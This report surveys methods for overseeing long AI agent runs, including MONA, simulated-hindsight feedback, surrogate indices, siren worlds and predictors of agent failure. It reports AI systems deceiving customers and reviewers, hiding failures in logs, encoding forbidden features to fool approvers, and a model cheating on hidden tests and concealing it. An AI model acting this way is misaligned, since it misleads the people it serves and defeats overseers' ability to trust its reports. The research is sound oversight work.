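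### What MONA gives up

The clearest example of this drawback is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players thought it was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it.

The limit is less strict than it sounds. Approval from a perfect forecaster would lead MONA to the best possible behaviour. A more realistic form of approval is an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do if she took over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this approval, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because the expert only has to recognise the most promising next step, not think of it.

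None of the three environments shows how much performance MONA loses when an overseer fails to appreciate an excellent strategy. In the loan and camera tests, all the reward MONA gave up came from cheating, and neither test contained such a strategy. To measure the loss, researchers would need tasks where such strategies exist and where they can verify the outcome independently.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice is now somewhat dated. In 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, which looks like a multi-step scheme. However, METR did catch it, and MONA is meant for schemes that nobody catches.

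### Showing people behaviour that never happened

MONA relies on the overseer's own forecast. Another approach is to generate a possible future and show it to her. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this, called ReQueST. The method first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses it to generate sequences of behaviour. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model is then trained on the labels before any agent acts on it.

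The program looks for four kinds of behaviour: those its reward model is uncertain about, those the model rates very highly, those it rates very badly, and those unlike any the program has shown before. Showing the highly rated ones helps check for reward hacking, because the overseer may see at once that the behaviour is bad. For the research agent, the program might invent a run in which the agent deletes a colleague's data to free up disk space. The overseer could label it unsafe without anyone losing data.

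In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map while avoiding a trap. During training it started far from the trap and rarely went near it, but after training it started right beside the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

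An invented sequence can be realistic or informative, and it is hard to make it both. ReQueST chooses the behaviour that maximises

informativeness + λ × log(probability under the learned model),

where a larger λ favours realism. On the map, the method needed unrealistic examples to find the trap. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic ones worked best. Reddy and colleagues suggest that unlikely images can be hard for a user to interpret, but their users were computer programs that always gave the right label. The results therefore don't show whether people can judge strange hypothetical runs.

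### Rating advice after a simulated consequence

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated futures to correct a weakness in ordinary human feedback. A person who rates advice right after receiving it is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the person sees a simulated consequence of the advice before rating it.

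The main test was an online shop where a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products. A customer who required one particular feature asked questions, then bought a product or left. Leaving scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among the products that had it, divided by the price she paid.

In one case, the customer needed an 8K television. Two models were 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 model was 8K, and she bought it, which has a value of −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model. Buying that one has a value of 1, and buying the $1,860 model would have a value of 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

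During training, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the consequences and chose between pairs of chatbots. When trained on immediate feedback, one small chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of its customers' decisions fell to −0.71. When trained on simulated hindsight, its rating was only 0.41, but the true value was 0.18.

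Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each kind of training. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
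| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (from returns) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. An overseer who judged by the first rating couldn't have told a chatbot that misled its customers from one that mostly helped them. (The regret rate here is simply how often people regretted a purchase, unlike the regret of a segment.)

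The people in this study tested the chatbots but didn't train them. To check whether the model's feedback resembled people's, Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and all ten matched. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about one time in 18.

Training with hindsight also left room for deception that the customer wouldn't notice. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, priced at $950 and $770. One chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model did. The simulated consequence showed her a dishwasher that met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain and never learned about the cheaper one. A simulated continuation of the research run could likewise show that the chosen method works without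 showing that a method the agent dropped would have worked better.

### Who forecasts, and who writes the forecast

RLHS's findings are a problem for foresight approval. If a chatbot can mislead people about a television, an agent might also mislead an overseer about the promise of a research idea, and MONA would reward it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent deception within a single step. They would address it with other methods, such as better tools for checking claims, and by keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

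They also have evidence against using hindsight. In a variant of the loan test, they calculated the approval by passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of a model and scoring its decision. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the application's tone again, because the tone influenced the frozen model and so let the agent manipulate the simulated outcome. Scoring a step by repeated completions has the same weakness, because if the research agent rigs the timing script, the completions that follow will look excellent.

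In the shop, Liang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by basing the simulated outcome on the product's true features, not the chatbot's claims, so a lie about resolution couldn't change what the customer later discovered. That separation is harder to keep in a long run, because any simulation of the research agent's remaining 80 steps has to start from the code and results the agent produced. The overseer can at least give the simulator the raw measurements and leave out the agent's account of them.

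If the judged system writes the continuation itself, its forecasts may also be less accurate, or training may favour optimism. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, the true value dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12. That model was a weaker forecaster, but the chatbot's reward still didn't depend on making the future look good. If the research agent instead wrote a forecast in its progress report and earned approval for it, training would favour optimistic forecasts.

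The simulation may also be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulated future gets longer, because less of what matters lies beyond its end. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, an 80-step continuation covers about 55% of the weight of an endless future, and covering 95% takes about 300 steps. But the proof concerns only the simulation's length, and a learned simulator's errors also grow with length. Anyone can look up a television's resolution, but a simulator would have to guess whether a new training method will help on larger models, and a detailed story might make that guess more convincing than it should be.

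The objection that foresight limits an agent to what its overseer can appreciate also has a partial answer. The overseer can ask the agent to explain its idea before she scores it, although this lets it try to persuade her of something false. She can also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. In the loan test, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. The overseer would then approve the scheme she wanted to prevent, so she would have to ask the forecasters both whether and how the agent will succeed.

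These dangers are greatest when the forecast is used as a reward, because training then reinforces whatever raises the forecast. An overseer who only wants to decide whether to stop or correct one run can use a simulated continuation more freely, for instance to find which faults in the first 20 steps would do the most damage later. The dangers return if she then rewards the agent for runs that look good in simulation.

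## Short-term measures used in place of long-term outcomes

When enough similar cases have finished, an overseer can look at how they turned out instead of relying on a simulated continuation. Medical researchers have long done this with *surrogates*, which are early measures, such as tumour size, used in place of the outcome they care about, such as how long the patient lives.

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), by the statistician R. L. Prentice, proposes a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. Once we know the history of that measure in a patient, knowing which treatment she received should not change our estimate of her risk. Tumour size fails this test for a drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart, because two patients with equally small tumours face different risks if only one of them took the drug.

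### The surrogate index

One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. They start with past cases for which they know both the early measures and the final outcome, and estimate

index(s, x) = E[outcome | early measures s, starting characteristics x].

They then run an experiment on new cases, calculate the index for each one, and compare the averages:

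estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether to tell its research agents to repeat surprising measurements. In 400 old runs, each extra milestone reached by step 20 raised the predicted chance that engineers would eventually use the agent's method by 3 percentage points, and each repeated measurement raised it by 5. The developer gives the new instruction to a random half of its agents. By step 20, those agents have reached an average of 0.5 fewer milestones than the others but repeated 0.8 more measurements. The estimated effect on the chance of use is −0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points. The developer gets this estimate without waiting six months for the actual outcome.

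The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, the two groups must differ systematically only in the instruction, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must meet Prentice's condition, which means the instruction can affect the outcome only through milestones and repeated measurements. If the instruction also makes agents reluctant to try bold ideas, the index misses that harm. Third, the same early measures must predict the same outcome in new runs as in old ones. They may not if the old agents repeated measurements because they had doubts and the new ones do it because the instruction requires it.

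Athey and colleagues prove that the early data and past cases alone are not enough to test these assumptions together. They also show that if Prentice's condition fails, but the treatment's effect outside the early measures is never larger than c, the estimate is off by at most c. Without such a limit, and if the outcome can take any value, the true effect could be anything.

A hidden cause that affects both milestones and final success can also distort the index. For example, easier tasks in old research runs lead to more milestones and more success, so milestones look more valuable than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes make the index overestimate long-term effects and can make a harmful change look beneficial. Both that paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose corrections.

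Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over the 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then set aside all but the first few quarters of the Riverside data and estimated the index from 13,725 people at three other sites.

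| Quarters of Riverside data | Early effect taken at face value (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, a sixth of the way through, taking the early effect at face value would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. The index corrected for the fading by using data from the other sites on how well early employment predicts later employment. After one quarter, though, the index was much too low, and the early effect taken at face value was closer to the true one.

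### Two weeks of data at Netflix

An overseer may care more about making the right decision than about the exact size of an effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test groups, each of which received a different version of the software that personalises the service. They used 14 days of data to predict each version's effect on a daily measure averaged over 63 days.

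The prediction and the full 63 days led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so someone who always answered "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. (The published figures also don't quite fit together. The index found no effect for about 86.5% of versions, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.)

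Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day data. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions that passed, and no version with a favourable index result proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed successes by running about 53% more experiments, since 1 / 0.65 is about 1.54, and that two-week tests would leave ample room for them.

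Netflix is an easy case, however, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days already observed, which are 22% of the period. People's habits also tend to persist from one week to the next, while a research agent may do 20 steps of work and abandon all of it at step 21.

Other companies have also found that effects rarely change sign over time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, largely agreed on this. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure.

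The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users. The controls on clickbait and on pages full of ads mattered most. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. An agent's progress reports could have a similar effect on an overseer if they hold her attention at every checkpoint and she only later finds that they contain little.

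### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

People who have frequent abnormal heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. The drugs reduced abnormal beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who tried one, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

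*Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

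A surrogate index built from untreated patients would have wrongly predicted that the drugs saved lives, because among those patients fewer abnormal beats went with a lower risk of death. But the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which the researchers could not identify, so Prentice's condition did not hold. More data on untreated patients would only have made the wrong prediction more precise. The researchers discovered the harm because they recorded deaths as well as abnormal beats.

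### When to stop a trial

CAST's researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide comparison because of harm. Researchers also stop trials early when a treatment already looks clearly better, or when the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. Statisticians call this last reason *futility* and measure it by *conditional power*, the chance that the finished trial will show a significant benefit, given the results so far.

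Suppose a completed trial will measure a drug's benefit with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the measured benefit must be at least 1.96 points to be statistically significant. Halfway through, the measured benefit is 0.7 points. For the two halves to average 1.96, the second half must show at least 3.22 points, and its standard error is 1.41 points because it has only half the patients. If the true benefit is 2.8 points, as the researchers hoped when they planned the trial, the second half has a 38% chance of reaching 3.22 points. If the true benefit is 0.7 points, as the first half suggests, the chance is only 4%.

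A rule to stop when conditional power falls below 20% would end this trial under one assumption and continue it under the other. An overseer at hour 8 of a run must also decide how much to trust its early results over what she believed before it began.

Trials that stop early because a drug looks good tend to exaggerate its benefit. Suppose the researchers in the example will stop halfway if the measured benefit is at least 4 points, and the true benefit is 2.8. About one trial in five will stop early, and the average measured benefit in those trials will be 4.8 points, because none of them can have a measured benefit below 4. If the true benefit is only 1.4 points, 3% of trials will stop early, but their average measured benefit will be 4.6 points, more than three times the true benefit.

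Stopping a trial early for harm can exaggerate the harm in the same way, although in CAST any exaggeration was small. In the early report, treated patients had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo, which is 2.4 times the risk.

The research agent had the same problem at step 17, when it repeated a measurement until the number looked good. An agent that stops measuring as soon as it sees a gain will report gains that are too large, even if it records every number honestly.

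Conditional power suits a batch of runs better than a single run. In a clinical trial, later patients resemble earlier ones, so results from the first half predict those from the second fairly well. In a single research run, the last 80 steps involve different work from the first 20, and the overseer has no other runs to learn from.

### Too few finished runs

Developers can run experiments more easily than hospitals can. They can start a hundred identical agents, randomly give half of them a new instruction, and repeat the experiment the next day. But they rarely have many completed, comparable runs with known long-term outcomes.

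Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, but few of these platforms have enough long experiments to learn good surrogates from. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix later checked whether a new early measure led to better launch decisions than its old one. Netflix compared the two measures on 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the ones it planned to run. It adopted the new measure and had calculated it for 257 experiments by the time of that paper.

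Suppose the developer of the research agent completes 50 runs, at a cost of $500,000, and waits six months to see which methods engineers use. If the early scores correlate at 0.45 with the outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.65. After six months the developer will probably have a new model, and a high score at step 20 may mean something different for it. The developer could learn faster by predicting only whether a run passes its final tests, but those tests are also a surrogate for whether engineers use the methods.

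Developers also have to decide which finished runs to count as successes. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and got very different results depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
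|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheated task as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to complete it without cheating. Leaving out cheated attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Any undetected cheating counts as success in all three rows.

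Whether to count cheated runs as successes would matter even more for a surrogate. If a developer built one from these runs and counted the cheated ones as successes, early signs of cheating would predict success, and an overseer who relied on the surrogate would favour runs that showed those signs.

### Picking the best of 100 prefixes

Even a surrogate that works well for the average run will overestimate the final result of the run that scores highest. Suppose a developer starts 100 research runs, scores them all at step 20, and finishes only the one with the highest score. The correlation between the early score and the final result is 0.45, as in the model of 100 equal steps. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected final result is only 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

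| Number of prefixes | Average early score of the best | Its expected final result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.46 |

The winner is still a good choice because it has a nearly 90% chance of finishing above average. But selecting this early may be a poor use of money. At $100 a step, taking 100 runs to step 20 costs $200,000. For the same price, the developer could finish 20 runs and keep the best, which would on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean if the final results are measured accurately.

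The early leader's advantage may or may not be real. In the model of 100 equal steps, the run that leads at step 20 is about 11 points above the average and should still be that far above it at step 100. It stands out less by then only because the other 80 steps have spread the runs further apart.

Measurement error can produce the same correlation but a much worse result. Suppose the true gains in training speed have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between measured and true gains is again 0.45. The largest of 100 measured gains will average 2.8 points, but that candidate's true gain will average less than 0.6. The overseer can address this by remeasuring the leading candidates and ignoring their original scores.

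Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If a fault in the timing script gives 1% of runs a false gain of 30%, more than any real method achieves, the developer will pick a faulty run 10% of the time when choosing from 10 prefixes and 63% of the time when choosing from 100, so a wider search makes the expected result worse.

### Training on the early judgement

Selection chooses among runs the agent would have produced anyway, whereas training changes what the agent does. The correlation of 0.45 applies to an agent that has not been rewarded for its early scores. Once training rewards those scores, the agent learns whatever raises them, whether or not it helps the outcome. MONA limits this by removing the incentive to set up later rewards, but an action that merely impresses the overseer still earns approval.

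Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when reviewers see only part of a run. A reviewer reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses the run that she believes is worth more. If a developer trains an agent on her choices in the usual way, the agent learns to maximise the apparent value of its runs. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate,

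where the last two terms are the reviewer's errors in each direction, and neither can be negative.

Suppose training produces the behaviour that looks best to the reviewer, but a different behaviour is best. The agent then has a higher apparent value than the best behaviour but a lower true value. By the formula, the reviewer must overestimate the agent more than she would the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and the reduced underestimation *overjustification* when it comes at the expense of true value. They prove that at least one must occur, assuming unlimited comparisons and a log determined entirely by what happened.

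Overjustification can make a run less valuable even though it leaves the overseer better informed. Suppose an honest research run is worth 10 points, but the overseer sees only a brief log and values it at 6. If the agent spends 30 steps documenting its work, the run is worth only 7, but the overseer can now see its full value. Training therefore favours the documented run. If the agent could hide a failed test so that a run worth 4 looked worth 8, training would favour that run even more.

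Lang and colleagues produced both effects in small simulations in which an agent installed software and a simulated reviewer read the log. In one, the agent could suppress error messages, and it learned to hide failures when the reviewer was too slow to suspect that a missing message meant a hidden failure. In the other, a successful installation left no message. If the reviewer was too suspicious when there was no message, the agent learned to produce long logs that she didn't want to read.

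A developer can try to correct for what the reviewer can't see. In four versions of these simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the reviewer's beliefs into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the reviewer's choices were compatible with more than one goal, so even a perfect model of her beliefs wasn't enough to identify the right one. With real people, the developer would also have to know what each reviewer believes when she reads a given log.

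Language models provide similar evidence. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues in which models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or information. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, and its ratings rose while its customers' decisions got worse.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that the model concealed misbehaviour, but didn't attribute this to reviewers seeing only part of the model's work. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low rate of observed misbehaviour is a surrogate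 for a low rate of actual misbehaviour, and it becomes less reliable if developers train on it.

### Futures chosen because they look good

An option can also look good but turn out badly even when no training is involved, if an overseer searches through enough possibilities. Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" thought experiment begins with a malicious AI that designs possible futures and shows them to people for approval. Nobody can inspect everything in a whole future, so the AI can design one that passes every check but contains terrible suffering where nobody will look.

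Armstrong then argues that, if such futures are possible, an exhaustive search for the future that does best on inspection can find one without an AI. Even when nothing terrible is hidden, the search will favour what he calls marketing worlds, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A society that is actually good also serves other purposes, so it will probably score lower.

The danger grows with the size of the search. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 simulated futures is acceptable, and 1 in a billion is a siren world that scores higher than any honest future. An overseer who inspects 10,000 futures will find about ten acceptable ones and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering a siren world. If she has a program search 10 billion futures for the highest score, it will almost certainly pick a siren world.

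Armstrong suggests searching through fewer possible futures. An overseer could accept the first future that is good enough, or consider only those that follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. At the rates above, there would be only about a 3% chance that these included a siren world.

Searching fewer futures doesn't raise the proportion of good ones. It helps only if deceptive futures are so rare that the search is unlikely to find any, and nobody knows how rare they are. If a developer has trained the simulator on inspectors' approval, deceptive futures may be common, and even the first one that looks acceptable could be deceptive.

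## How well automated predictors foresee an agent's failure

Developers can measure how well early judgement works on ordinary agent runs, though nobody can count the siren worlds among possible futures. Ordinary runs end within hours, and a known answer or a test then shows which ones succeeded. Several groups ran the same basic experiment in 2026. They took runs with known outcomes and gave a predictor only a prefix of each one. The predictor estimated the risk of failure, and the researchers usually scored its estimates by AUROC.

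The scores range from about 0.5 to 0.95. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the predictor reads, how much of the run it sees, and whether the researchers compare runs of the same task or of different tasks.

### An agent's confidence during a search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues gave five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, questions that require research, taken from three benchmarks. Each model tried each question eight times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to the words it wrote.

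An agent's confidence at its final step predicted well whether its answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. Using an agent's lowest confidence so far, instead of its latest, raised the midpoint score only from 0.60 to 0.62.

The agents rated how likely each step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues also asked one of the models for the chance that its current path would lead to the right answer. The early scores were still weak, so the wording of the request probably doesn't explain the result.

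The proposed cause is *path switching*: agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence is about a path they won't finish. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It found the answer only after it switched to the Nobel Prize clue and then combined the clues.

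Li and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch of approach in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. The average run had 8.5 switches. The true number is probably higher, since the method found only 76% of the switches in a sample that people checked by hand.

Before an agent last switched paths, its confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15). Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions. Path switching fits the data, but some of the pattern could arise just because those five steps bring the agent closer to the end of the run, when it has often either found an answer or run out of ideas. An overseer also can't tell at the time which switch will be the last.

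Early confidence was more informative in coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, only half of the runs contained a switch. Li and colleagues suggest this is because changes to files last, unlike the effects of a web search.

| What the predictor used | AUROC at the midpoint | AUROC at completion |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, research questions, average of five models | 0.60 | 0.85 |
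| Confidence, GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Repeated failed searches, GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Confidence, three models on Terminal-Bench | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.79 to 0.87 |

For the third row, a second model, GLM-5.1, read the prefix and looked for signs of trouble. Until the end, it predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did, which suggests that an overseer should look at what an agent has done before asking how confident it is. This was a small test with one agent and one benchmark.

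### Stopping 57 runs out of 100

An AUROC of 0.60 is hard to picture, so suppose an overseer stops every run in which the agent's confidence is below 0.8 at the midpoint. On average, 62% of the runs in the study failed. The rule caught 62% of the failures (its *recall*), and 68% of the runs it flagged did fail (its *precision*). For 100 runs, that gives:

- failures it flags: 0.62 × 62 ≈ 38
- all runs it flags: 38.4 / 0.68 ≈ 57
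- successes it flags: 57 − 38 ≈ 18, after rounding

If the overseer stopped the 57 flagged runs, she would lose about 18 of the 38 runs that were going to succeed. If she stopped 57 runs at random, she would lose about 21. A flagged run still has a 32% chance of success, so it would be worth finishing at the prices in the earlier example.

Li and colleagues averaged precision and recall separately over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so results for any particular set of 100 runs may differ from these figures. The rule may also work better for some agents than for others.

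If the overseer waits until the runs finish, the same threshold flags about 30, of which only one or two are successes. She has saved nothing on those runs, but she knows which ones to try again. A threshold of 0.9 flags about 47 of the 62 failures and 6 of the 38 successes.

Li and colleagues compared the two ways of using confidence. In one, the agent paused to rethink its plan whenever its confidence fell below 0.8. In the other, it finished the run, then started again if its final confidence was below 0.9, knowing that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, starting again gave more accurate answers with both models they tested, on all three benchmarks.

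### More promising signals

An agent's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, may contain information that its stated confidence does not. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations to predict, after each of the first six rounds of a run, whether the run would fail. They used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game called TextCraft and a simulated shop called WebShop.

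In TextCraft, classifiers using the agents' activations predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two of the models after a single round. In WebShop, AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. Classifiers that used only the agents' behaviour did worse throughout. For another model in WebShop, the activation-based classifiers were also close to useless in the first two rounds.

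The system stops a run when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Because it checks six times, it can wrongly stop more successful runs than a single check would. Two checks that each stop 2% of successful runs will together stop 2% if they stop the same runs, but 4% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds jointly. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the system saved 25% to 60% of tokens, depending on the model and environment. With a target of 95%, it saved 14% to 45%.

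A developer who wants to guarantee such a target needs many successful runs for testing. If the system stops none of n successful runs in a fresh test, the developer can be 95% confident that it keeps at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of successful runs. Guaranteeing 99% at that confidence takes 299 successful runs. For research runs at $10,000 each, those would cost nearly $3 million, not counting the failed runs.

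In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report the highest scores. They turned each action and its result into a list of numbers representing their meaning, so a run becomes a path through a space. Successful and failed runs of the same task tend to follow different paths. Simple classifiers trained on about 33 finished runs of a task predicted the outcomes of other runs of that task with AUROCs of up to 0.95.

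Fitting a separate classifier to every task takes a lot of data, so Gill and colleagues also built Precog-RM, a model that learns from many tasks what separates success from failure. On a new task, it needs only a few labelled runs, and it measures whether the latest run is closer to the successes or the failures. With two successes and two failures, it did at least as well as the best task-specific classifiers did with eight of each.

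These scores are all for complete runs. A version for unfinished runs makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. In a test of how well agents call software functions, it stopped 37% of runs and was correct for 90% of those. Stopping early saved 20% of all steps in the customer-service test and 16% in the function-calling test. If the stopped runs were of typical length, they were on average more than halfway through when they were stopped. On medical diagnosis, the predictions were close to chance.

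Such a predictor can also shorten training, where a developer runs each task many times and a mistaken stop produces only one wrong reward. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to cut the computation for training a customer-service agent by 47%. The agent's success rate rose from 20.8% to 31.9%, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training, a 3.1-point gap that is within the variation between repeated trainings. A more aggressive version saved 63% of the computation, but the agent's success rate reached only 28.3%.

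### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A failed run may begin well, so if a developer labels all its prefixes as failures, a predictor learns to flag good work. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model find the *key step* in each failed run, the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They labeled only the prefixes from that step onward as failing. In a check of 150 runs, the model's key step was within one step of the human-chosen step 80% of the time.

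One predictor counted repeated actions, loops and error messages. A version of it also asked the agent ten times what it intended to do next and measured how much the answers varied. That version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 across five models and two benchmarks of website tasks.

With key-step labels and a threshold of 0.5, the predictor wrongly stopped about 28% of successful runs, compared with 87% to 93% when it was trained on final outcomes. Part of this improvement comes from labeling fewer prefixes as failing. This lowers the predicted risks overall, so fewer cross the threshold.

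The share of failing runs it catches for a given share of successful runs lost is more informative. If an overseer accepts losing 5% of successful runs, the best version stops about 23% of failing runs after the key step and before they would have ended. At 20%, it stops about 44%.

Unlike the others, this predictor estimates whether a run has already gone wrong, not whether it will eventually fail, so it can miss a run that fails because of something that hasn't happened yet. But an overseer who wants to correct a run needs to know when it went wrong. For the research agent, an alarm at the repeated measurement in step 17 would be more useful than an estimate at step 20 that the run has a 70% risk of failure.

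### Hard tasks and failing runs

Most of these AUROCs are *pooled*, which means that the researchers compared failed and successful runs from many different tasks. A predictor can do well on such comparisons by recognising hard tasks, as noted at the start. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a reanalysis from October 2026, measures how much this matters. It splits the pooled score into two parts:

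pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

where w is the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model.

For example, an agent tried two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

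| | 9 successes on the easy task | 1 success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure on the easy task | 9 ties | 1 wrong |
| 9 failures on the hard task | 81 right | 9 ties |

With each tie counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. All 18 pairs from the same task are ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The predictor identifies the hard task but does not distinguish between attempts at the same task that will fail and those that will succeed.

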